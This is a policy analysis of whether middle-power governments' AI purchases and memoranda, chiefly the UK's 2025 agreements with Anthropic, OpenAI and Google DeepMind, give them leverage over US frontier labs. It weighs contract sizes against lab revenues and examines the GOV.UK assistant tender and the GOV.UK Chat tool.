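# Do middle-power governments' AI purchases give them leverage over US frontier labs?

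## What are these governments buying, and what would count as leverage?

Since early 2025, governments of countries with no leading AI developer have signed agreements with the American companies that build the most capable models. The United Kingdom signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a year. Australia signed with Anthropic in 2026, Malta arranged a year of OpenAI's paid chatbot for its citizens, and the United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in OpenAI's data centre programme. The deals range from large sums to no money at all. Each raises the question of what the government can make the company do, after signing, that it would not have done anyway.

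Frontier labs are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. For government buyers, these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the American group Alphabet. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost every other state uses the models through programming interfaces and cloud services. The buyer sends requests, and the model stays on machines run by the lab or a cloud company.

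### Which governments count as middle powers

"Middle power" is a term from international relations that has no settled definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a state's position in the AI industry. A middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate how models are built, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some power over how companies deploy them. The paper counts a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold taken from California's Senate Bill 53. By outside estimates, no company headquartered in the twenty jurisdictions had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release their own, smaller general-purpose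 models.

The sample runs from the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany to Kenya and Peru. Chatham House, a London think tank, uses "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop and govern it. Defining them by their position relative to the US and China works better for a question about buying, because it picks out the states that must get the best models from foreign companies. Economic weight still matters, because the purchases have to be large enough for a lab to notice. Malta, with roughly half a million people, hardly qualifies, and its deal is useful mainly as an example of what a lab sells.

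The European Union doesn't fit the label "middle power" well. It is a bloc whose larger members also act alone, and Schwab and colleagues count France and Germany separately from it. It is also the only jurisdiction in their sample that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. If a lab gives way to the EU, the reason may well be the law rather than sales.

The Gulf states are a difficult case for a different reason: they own parts of the labs. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, held stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in Anthropic and xAI, and a Saudi state-backed company had invested in xAI. Such a government is both a customer and an investor, and may also lease data centres to the lab.

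### What changes hands

The simplest purchase is access to a model. Malta's scheme, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, gives citizens a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, if they complete an AI course written by the University of Malta. The announcement gives no price. Governments also use models inside their own software. UK officials use a program called Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sort the public's replies to policy consultations, according to *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

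A custom service involves the lab more closely, because its staff help build it. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants so that the government can later maintain the system alone.

It is less clear who pays whom for data centres. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for foreign governments, it offered to help build computing capacity inside partner countries, supply a customised ChatGPT and jointly raise a start-up fund. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's own infrastructure project. OpenAI may also become a customer of the British site. According to its *Introducing Stargate UK*, it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 graphics processors' worth of capacity in early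 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. A government that helps such a project go ahead is helping one of the lab's suppliers. Governments can also pay in kind. Iceland traded language data for access, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of what companies sell to governments as AI sovereignty.

Equity gives an investor part of the company but no right to use its models. Gulf funds have bought equity, and so has Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, which co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). A later round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a billion dollars at that price buys about 0.1% of the company.

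Some governments have also signed memoranda of understanding, which are statements of shared intentions, with AI labs. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) end with the same clause, which describes each memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements" and leaves future procurement decisions open. Britain signed a third, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), in December. The Australian Government (2026) also signed a memorandum with Anthropic.

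A memorandum of this kind is not a purchase. The two British texts set no price, quantity or delivery date, and neither side could go to court if the other did nothing. Much of the OpenAI text lists what the partnership "may include". A memorandum also gives the lab no revenue that the government could threaten to withdraw. It can lead to a purchase, and Anthropic presents the GOV.UK assistant as one of the first major outcomes of its memorandum. A lab might also accommodate a government now in the hope of contracts later, but the leverage would then come from the expected contracts, which the memorandum is worded not to promise.

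### Four things a government can gain

Each of these arrangements gives a government one or more of four things. The first is access, which means being allowed to use a model, including an early or restricted one. A Maltese citizen with a free year of ChatGPT Plus, for instance, has gained access. The second is commercial terms, which cover price, data location, support, continuity of service and remedies if the service stops. For example, OpenAI's data residency option lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally.

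Local behaviour is how the version of a model supplied to one country or government answers, and what it refuses. Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026) that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE government, tuned to the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. General behaviour is how a model behaves for all users, and the company policies that set this. A government would influence general behaviour if, for example, OpenAI changed a rule for all users because that government wanted it to.

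OpenAI limits how far it will adapt its models for individual countries. Its policy on national versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), says that localisation may alter language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI was piloting the first such version with students in Estonia. The binding rules in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, apply in every country. OpenAI says it revises the Model Spec in light of what its teams hear from people around the world. Governments may therefore be able to persuade OpenAI to change the rules, but paying for its models does not give them the right to decide those changes.

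The subscriptions, custom services and data centres on offer concern access, commercial terms and local behaviour. Equity could in principle affect general behaviour, since shareholders may have votes or informal influence over management.

### When a gain counts as leverage

Leverage is the ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise do, because refusing would hurt it more than complying. A government can gain from a purchase without having leverage. The first half of the definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman has power over drivers if he makes them turn left when they would have gone straight on.

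Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the probability that B acts when A applies pressure, and p<sub>2</sub> the probability that B acts when A does not. A's power over B, for that act and that means of pressure, is

M = p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him. M is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. The same calculation applies to labs. If a lab would have opened a local data service with probability 0.8 without a large government contract, and with probability 0.9 once the government signed one, the contract accounts for only 0.1, although the government will probably claim full credit for the service.

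The second half of the definition, about cost, is narrower than Dahl's. If a government laboratory shows a company a flaw in its model and the company fixes it, the laboratory has changed the company's behaviour by informing it. With leverage, the company gives way because it stands to lose something. If the company expects a profit of V from a contract, believes the government will cancel with probability p if it refuses, and would lose C by making the change, then it has a financial reason to agree only when p × V exceeds C. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing a contract worth $20 million in profit is an expected loss of $2 million. That is enough to justify a $1 million change to where data is stored, but far too little to justify a $10 million change to the product everyone uses. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a concession on general behaviour should normally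 be harder to obtain than one on commercial terms.

The value of p depends largely on each side's outside option, meaning what it can do if there is no deal. A threat to cancel is weak when the government has no comparable alternative, and weaker still when the lab could sell the same capacity to someone else.

A government's purchases give it leverage if the company does something it would not otherwise have done, and does so because of the buyer's money. An announcement can't show this because it only records what the parties say they will do. OpenAI, for example, has since shelved Stargate UK, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Even when a company keeps its promise, it may only be carrying out its existing sales plan. Dahl describes a company president whose senior staff obey every new policy at once. It turns out that the head of sales had proposed each one to him beforehand. It therefore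 helps to find out whether the government or the company first proposed a commitment.

Coinciding interests don't count as leverage either. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) describes the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck, where luck is the chance of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. A government that wants its civil servants to use ChatGPT is lucky because OpenAI wants that too. A government that wants labs to cooperate on safety testing may also be lucky, since Anthropic describes its work with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as part of its own long-standing commitment.

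Lukes and Haglund think the distinction between luck and power lets the powerful off too lightly. They argue that business owners constrain politicians just by carrying on business, since governments need the economy to do well, and that people who get their way year after year are not merely lucky. Similarly, a lab might quietly drop a policy because it expects a big customer to dislike it, and no request would appear in the record. The test can allow for this, since a silent customer is still a cause if the lab would have acted differently without the customer's money, but that is harder to prove. One kind of evidence is whether countries that paid nothing got the same treatment. Another comes from disputes. Keith Dowding, whose account of luck Lukes and Haglund criticise, held that people who are lucky without being powerful will be unable to respond when someone challenges their interests.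 The most useful cases are therefore those in which a lab and a government wanted different things.

### What "sovereign AI" means to sellers and buyers

Much of this spending is called sovereign AI, which generally means AI that a state controls to some degree. People who use the term differ on how much control they mean, and over what. Jang's *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* studies how the media, states and companies use the phrase, and finds that it often hides deep dependence on foreign firms, especially American ones.

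Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has the most ambitious definition of sovereign AI. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an article on the company's blog, defines it as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Nvidia can sell equipment to any country that attempts this, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite a figure of roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, from sovereign AI. OpenAI sells access but not ownership. It used "sovereign capacity" in Britain to mean OpenAI models running on computers there, and its *Introducing Stargate UAE* described governments building sovereign capability "in coordination with the U.S. government". The big cloud companies sell control over data and operations, for example by letting customers hold their own encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any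 order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still applies to them.

The US government also promotes American AI as a route to sovereignty. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a newsletter essay, describes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling governments that they can have sovereign infrastructure, data and models by adopting American technology now while their own companies catch up.

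Buyers differ just as much. Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that the EU has proposed to keep foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work, while Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can switch between them. In its memorandum with OpenAI, DSIT described the British goal as continuing to drive critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology, which a country could do without controlling any model.

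*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines the term strictly, as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. It makes a comparison with air power, where a country that can buy fighter aircraft but cannot design and build them will always rely on a foreign partner. It proposes two measures of sovereignty, the share of a nation's computing power that is its own and the share of its frontier models that are its own. A country that runs only American models scores zero on the second measure, however many data centres it has. Few governments could do much better, and Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the United States and China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the term "partial sovereignty", since real national systems mix domestic and foreign parts.

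Sovereignty over AI can be partial, so it helps to specify which part a country has. Sovereignty over data concerns where records are kept and who can read them. Over computing, it concerns who owns and runs the machines, and over models, who holds the trained parameters and can change them. Which government can legally order the service to stop is a separate matter. A country may own the building and the chips, keep every record at home, and still run a closed model that it cannot inspect or modify. Meinhardt and colleagues describe OpenAI's offer this way. Such a country has better commercial terms than before, but a usable alternative model matters most for bargaining with the lab, because the government can fall back on it if it walks away. One option is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

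## How much do these governments matter to the labs as customers?

A government that can switch to another supplier can still be too small a customer for the lab to mind losing. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (their latest sales projected over a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the total at $105 billion in August, with more than $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic. Their combined annualised revenue had been $30 billion at the start of the year. By the end of October, Anthropic alone had reached $80 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

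A fast-growing company's run rate exceeds what it has earned so far. Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google DeepMind has no comparable figure because it belongs to Alphabet, which took in $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising.

Growth on this scale has made any one contract less important. The table compares a hypothetical contract of $100 million a year with Anthropic's revenue. The revenue figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the company's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and the last is Sacra's estimate.

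| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 244% |
| 2024 | $386 million | 26% |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 2.2% |
| End of October 2026, annualised | $80 billion | 0.13% |

A government that spent $100 million in 2024 would have been one of Anthropic's most important customers, but the same amount would now be about an eighth of 1% of its revenue.

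### What governments spend

There is no public total for what Britain, or any other middle power, pays OpenAI or Anthropic. British departments publish contract notices and monthly lists of their larger payments, but when a department buys a model through a cloud company or consultancy, it pays the reseller, and the lab's name may not appear. Anthropic made about 47% of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a newswire item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). By the same account, about a third of its revenue came from outside the United States. That is roughly $1.5 billion, which includes sales to foreign companies and individual subscribers as well as governments.

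Two press accounts of the prospectus give no figure for government sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the risks Anthropic sees in selling to governments, and Sacra breaks revenue down by customer size.

List prices give a rough sense of scale. A standard business seat on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, costs $20 a month with annual billing. Britain has about 550,000 civil servants, so a seat for each of them would cost about $132 million a year, or 0.17% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Heavy use would cost more. The consultancy Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, so Anthropic already has one private customer nearly as large as the British civil service. Seats for the whole British public sector, about six million people including nurses and teachers,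 would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or 1.8% of that revenue.

At that size a government would stand out among Anthropic's customers. No single customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the largest five together supplied about a quarter, or an average of about $1.7 billion each. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and their average was about $2.2 million. A ministry with a $10 million contract would be a good customer by that standard, but one of many. About 80% of revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sales were much more concentrated in 2025, when two customers generated nearly a quarter of revenue, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

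The United States government is a far bigger buyer than any middle power, and it has tried withdrawing its business from one lab. In February 2026, during a dispute over how the government could use Anthropic's models, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Defense Department, which had announced a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025, designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses". Its revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

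The order may still have cost Anthropic some revenue, since the company might have grown even faster without it. A federal judge also blocked the Pentagon's measure in August. But any loss was too small to notice next to the demand from businesses. A middle power that cancelled its contracts would presumably do less damage.

### The ChatGPT Plus proposal

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed giving everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus, which could have cost as much as £2 billion. This would have made Britain a very large customer, but people close to the talks told the paper that Kyle had never taken the idea very seriously. The memorandum that DSIT and OpenAI signed in July 2025 contains no such scheme, and no agreement appears to have followed.

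The £2 billion deal, then worth about $2.7 billion, would have equalled about a fifth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which was $13.07 billion according to a leaked audited statement cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By August 2026, the same sum was less than 7% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

The headline figure probably exaggerates what OpenAI stood to gain. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so 69 million subscriptions would cost more than $16 billion a year at full price. A £2 billion deal therefore meant either that OpenAI would give a discount of over 80% or that most people would never sign up. OpenAI would also have lost the fees its existing British subscribers were paying.

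Even so, this is the only reported case in which a middle power's purchases would have been large enough for a lab to worry about losing them. In return, the country would have gained access. Malta later arranged something similar for citizens who complete a course, but its bill must be far smaller. If all half a million residents qualified and the government paid full price, it would pay $120 million a year, about 0.3% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

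### Two conditions for a concession

A government can use a contract to win a concession from a lab only if two conditions hold. First, losing the contract must hurt the lab more than granting the concession would. Second, the government must be better off leaving than staying if the lab refuses, or its threat to leave won't be credible. Without a credible threat, the lab can refuse and expect to keep the business.

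Suppose, with invented figures, that a government pays a lab $100 million a year, that the lab's total revenue is $50 billion, and that its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) is 40% on both. The contract then yields $40 million a year in gross profit. The margin is realistic, since PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026.

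The government asks for a local version of the model, tuned to its language and administrative rules, which would cost the lab $5 million a year. If the lab believes it will otherwise lose the contract, it should agree, because the $5 million is less than the $40 million it would lose.

Now suppose the government wants a change for all users instead. The change costs little to make, but some customers elsewhere dislike it and switch to a rival. The lab loses 40 cents of profit for each dollar they would have spent, so it gains from agreeing only if it loses less than $100 million of revenue, or 0.2% of its total.

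The same comparison works for any contract. Let r be the revenue from the contract, R the lab's total revenue, m the margin on both, and s the share of total revenue that a general change would drive away. The change is worth granting only when

m × r > m × s × R, which simplifies to s < r / R

A buyer can win a general change only if the change would drive away a smaller share of the lab's revenue than the buyer supplies. The lab's profit margin doesn't affect this limit, because it applies equally to both losses. If the lab thinks the government has only a one-in-four chance of leaving, the limit falls from 0.2% to 0.05% of revenue. The local version would still be worth granting, because it costs $5 million and the expected loss from refusing is $10 million.

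Local changes should be cheaper to buy than general ones. The cost of a local version depends on the engineering and testing it needs, and stays about the same if the lab doubles in size. A general change that customers dislike costs the lab more as its revenue grows. At Anthropic's October run rate, the $100 million contract could justify losing only 0.125% of revenue.

A lab can lose far more revenue by enforcing its general rules than a $100 million contract would replace. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic would give up that revenue if it cut off all of them.

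The prediction applies only to general changes that other customers would notice and dislike. If a ministry points out that a model misstates its country's tax law, the lab can correct the mistake for everyone at almost no expense, and probably would even if the ministry bought nothing. But some local versions create problems for the lab that far outweigh the engineering expense. A version that avoided criticism of a country's rulers might put off customers elsewhere who read about it, and other governments might ask for the same treatment.

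Because of the second condition, a request can fail even if it would cost the lab little. Continuing the invented example, suppose the service is worth $150 million a year to the government, which leaves it $50 million better off after paying for it. A rival's service would leave it $55 million better off, but moving staff and software would cost $20 million in the first year. If the lab refuses the local version, the government gains $50 million that year by staying and $35 million by leaving. It will probably stay, however much it wants the local version, and a lab that can work this out has no need to spend the $5 million.

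If the government had kept its data and software easy to move, so that switching cost only $3 million, it would gain $52 million by leaving. The lab would then have to offer something to keep it. A government can also pay the $5 million instead of threatening to leave, which is how organisations usually buy custom software.

### How much a lost contract really costs

The example assumes that when a customer leaves, the lab loses all the profit on the contract. A lab that is short of computing power may lose much less, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's third-quarter loss followed heavy spending on capacity rented at short notice. If a government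 had cancelled a contract that summer, Anthropic could have rented a little less.

Governments would matter more to the labs as customers if demand weakened. Anthropic has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly $70 billion of it due within a year of September 2026. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of revenue that the company had yet to record. Many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could stop spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies starting to balk at the cost of AI. A lab with idle machines must still pay for them, so it saves little by not serving a customer and loses nearly the whole price of a cancelled contract. In a slump, a government offering a firm ten-year contract could be worth much more to a lab than it is during a shortage.

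### When a government is worth more than its bill

A government contract can also bring in other customers, because a bank or hospital may take it as a sign that the product is safe to use. If the contract in the invented example also helped the lab win $400 million of private sales, the lab would stand to lose $200 million of profit instead of $40 million. A general change would then be worth granting if it reduced the lab's revenue by less than 1%.

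The effect is hard to measure, but Anthropic evidently thinks that official disapproval can make other customers think less of a lab. It warned investors that measures such as the US export restrictions of June 2026 could create "negative perceptions among existing and prospective customers". Cancelling a pilot on GOV.UK would be much less serious than an export ban, but to avoid the embarrassment a lab might still spend more than the pilot earns.

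The contract may also be a way into a national market. Civil servants and students who learn to work with ChatGPT may later choose to pay for it themselves, which could explain why a lab would sell to a small country cheaply. If so, the government's bargaining position is strongest before it signs, because once people are used to the product, the lab has much of what it wanted from the deal. A government that can close its market to a company has an even stronger threat, but that threat comes from its power to regulate and doesn't depend on buying anything.

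Several governments that make the same demand also matter more to a lab than one government does. Ten governments with $100 million contracts would together supply 2% of the hypothetical lab's revenue, whether they buy jointly or make the same demand separately.

Competition between the labs makes each government contract matter more to them, because losing one may strengthen a rival. It has also improved commercial terms for all customers, including governments. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, while OpenAI was cutting its own prices aggressively. In Barry's terms, governments were lucky, because the price cuts did not depend on any threat they had made.

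A lab may also turn down a profitable concession. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors could reject a local version on those grounds even if the contract were worth eight times what the version cost. They could also make a general change at a loss if a government persuaded them it was right.

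### Where else a government could go

The easiest replacement for one American lab is another. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them when a new release changes which model is better at a task. Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A government that buys through a cloud service offering several models can also switch between labs, which should help it bargain over price, support and data location. Being able to switch is less useful when the government objects to a rule that all the labs share, or worries about American law, which applies to all of them.

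Custom work makes it harder for a government to change supplier, because the people who built the system understand it best. If civil servants can maintain the GOV.UK assistant without Anthropic's engineers, as planned, Britain will find it easier to switch, which improves its position in later negotiations even if Anthropic never concedes anything.

Customers can switch away from all the American labs by using open-weight models. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek release models that customers can adapt and run through independent hosting companies. Sacra counts both companies among Anthropic's competitors for developers' work. Cursor, an American coding platform, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But some governments will rule these models out because they are Chinese.

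Running such a model takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and processing requests takes more. American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise to keep none of the customer's data. A government that wanted to avoid American jurisdiction would need to run the model on its own machines or find a host elsewhere.

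Whether an open-weight model could replace a closed one depends on the task. Consult, the British government's tool for sorting replies to consultations, ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The government could switch Consult to an open-weight model and lose very little, so a threat to do so would be credible, although the contract is probably too small to matter to OpenAI. Finding weaknesses in government computer systems before attackers do is harder to move to an open-weight model, because an attacker with a better model would have an immediate advantage. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5.1, a version of its Fable 5.1 model with different safeguards, only through restricted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A government that relies on that access would struggle to replace it, so a threat to give it up would not be credible.

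## What did the United Kingdom's 2025 memoranda secure?

Britain's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not commit it to buying anything. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who signed both, said in the announcement by OpenAI (2025) that the OpenAI agreement would give the country "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward". The memorandum contains no clause that would provide the influence over general behaviour he seemed to be describing.

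### What each side undertook

Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. It mainly concerns how AI could help people find government information and services online, which DSIT and Anthropic say they are "collaborating to explore". They also "intend to deepen" the partnership by looking at scientific research, the AI supply chain, support for start-ups and universities, and the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. They "will continue" their joint research through AISI.

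Only one sentence in the memorandum with Anthropic places a duty on one side alone, and that side is the government, which "will prioritize" public needs, privacy and trust in the services it builds. Anthropic had launched its Economic Index that same week, according to Fortune (2025), so Britain had little need for a memorandum to learn from it. The deal was not exclusive, and the government said it would seek similar ones with other AI companies.

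The OpenAI memorandum, which Kyle signed with Sam Altman in July, covers more topics, in vaguer language. In three sentences, DSIT and OpenAI state that they "will" identify uses for AI, identify "potential routes" to building infrastructure, and improve their understanding of the models' capabilities and risks. All the more specific plans follow the word "may", which appears five times. The partners may work on tools for justice, defence and education, and may explore OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, where the government offers data centre developers faster planning and power connections. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

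| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone will | Nothing | Work with DSIT to identify routes to new infrastructure |
| The government alone will | Put public needs, privacy and trust first | Nothing |
| Both will | Continue joint research through AISI | Identify uses for AI; study and reduce security risks |
| Both may, or intend to, explore | Science, supply chains, start-ups, data on AI use | Public-service tools, training, Growth Zones, a programme for sharing technical information |
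| How models must behave | No clause | No clause |
| Price, service guarantee, remedy | No clause | No clause |

The closest thing to a clause on behaviour is a line in the OpenAI memorandum about possibly "partnering to develop safeguards that protect the public and uphold democratic values". It doesn't specify a model, a safeguard, or who would decide whether a safeguard was good enough. British officials could not cite any sentence in the memorandum that OpenAI had broken if it released a model they thought unsafe.

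The December 2025 memorandum between DSIT and Google DeepMind is more definite, though it is not a contract. The company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, and officials can at least tell whether they have received it.

### How the government bought the GOV.UK assistant

The jobseekers' assistant that Anthropic is helping to build is the clearest product of its relationship with the British government. About six weeks after Anthropic signed its memorandum, DSIT published an early notice, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025). DSIT invited companies that had developed their own large language models, and said the first stage was not for consultancies or licence resellers unless they joined another bidder. It put the value at £0, was not obliged to run a procurement afterwards, and would not pay any company's costs.

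The tender, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), followed in August. "Agentic" means that the software can carry out steps for the user as well as answer questions. DSIT again put the value at £0, for a year starting on 1 October 2025, with a possible extension to April 2027. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), the industry association techUK told its members that the main supplier would work unpaid for 12 months and that DSIT would probably offer paid contracts for supporting work such as integration, security and testing. techUK acknowledged that the lack of payment would limit who could take part. A lab with billions in revenue can lend engineers for a year much more easily than a small software firm can.

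DSIT announced in January 2026 that it had chosen Anthropic, nearly four months after the planned start. In March, DSIT's procurement record still listed only the two notices and no award notice setting out the final terms. According to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026), pilots were due to begin later in the year. The first contract period in the tender ended on 1 October 2026, and it's not clear whether any jobseekers have used the assistant. DSIT had hoped to offer it to everyone in 2026/27 if the pilot went well.

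A year of unpaid engineering is a commercial gain, and it may be a small case of leverage. Anthropic presumably wouldn't have lent the government engineers without the prospect of a national contract, and if it had refused, that contract might have gone to OpenAI or Google. But technology companies often give large customers a free trial, and the cost to Anthropic was probably modest.

The memorandum's own contribution is harder to establish because DSIT held an open competition. If it was fair, a company without a memorandum could have won. Anthropic may still have had a head start. According to DSIT's March notice, officials had already used "two-way partnerships" with AI companies to find out what agents could do, and a company in such a partnership also learns what the officials want.

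Because the government pays nothing, it has no fee to withhold. It can still end the pilot or refuse to move to the next stage, and Anthropic has a reason to care because the pilot could lead to a paid national service.

### A chatbot that changed suppliers

GOV.UK Chat, a separate tool, answers questions using official guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, tested it in two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions (GDS, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). GDS opened the tool to GOV.UK app users without publicity in March 2026 and officially launched it in May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026).

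GDS first built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology and later moved it to Anthropic's. OpenAI's announcement of its July 2025 memorandum mentioned a government chatbot for small businesses that used its models, apparently an early version of GOV.UK Chat. By October, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of how the tool works, listed Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, without explaining the change. The change shows that Britain can replace one American lab with another for this kind of work, and that OpenAI's memorandum did not protect its place as a supplier.

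The system's design helps explain why switching was possible. The government's software first checks each question for personal details, such as a phone number, and rejects it if it finds any. Claude then sorts the question by type. The software searches an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, divided into roughly 700,000 passages, and sends the most relevant passages to Claude with an instruction to rely on them and ignore what it learned in training. Claude then reviews the draft answer for tone, quality and anything that amounts to personal advice. If the answer passes, the user receives it with links to the original pages.

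GOV.UK Chat answers from official guidance and declines to give advice. GDS created this local behaviour by writing its own instructions and filters, without retraining Claude or asking Anthropic to do so. Any paying customer can do the same. Most of the work should also transfer to another company's model, although GDS would have to test it again.

This kind of control is limited because Anthropic still decides how Claude is trained and what it refuses. The government has to adapt when Anthropic replaces a model, and GDS says it constantly monitors the model for changes that could affect the service.

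The record also describes some of the commercial terms. The model ran in the government's own Amazon account, using Amazon's Irish region, with a setting that let Amazon process requests at other European sites. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months in an encrypted database. Under "procurement procedure", DSIT wrote "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", without explaining the term or giving a price. Anthropic can't have earned much from the early service. Even at a dollar a question, far more than the model is likely to cost, the first 15,000 questions would have brought in only $15,000.

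### What departments can buy without a memorandum

British public bodies can get more definite terms through ordinary procurement than through the memoranda. The reseller Generation Digital lists *Anthropic (Claude)* on G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of approved cloud services. It promises support during office hours and discounts that start at 5% on annual contracts above £250,000 and reach 20% above £5 million. Customers typically receive credits against their fees if the service falls below its guaranteed availability, so a council that buys Claude this way may have a remedy that the technology secretary did not get in the memorandum.

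The same customer must accept Anthropic's usage policy and, under this listing, cannot choose where its data is stored. Spending more lowers the price but doesn't give the customer any say in what Claude will do.

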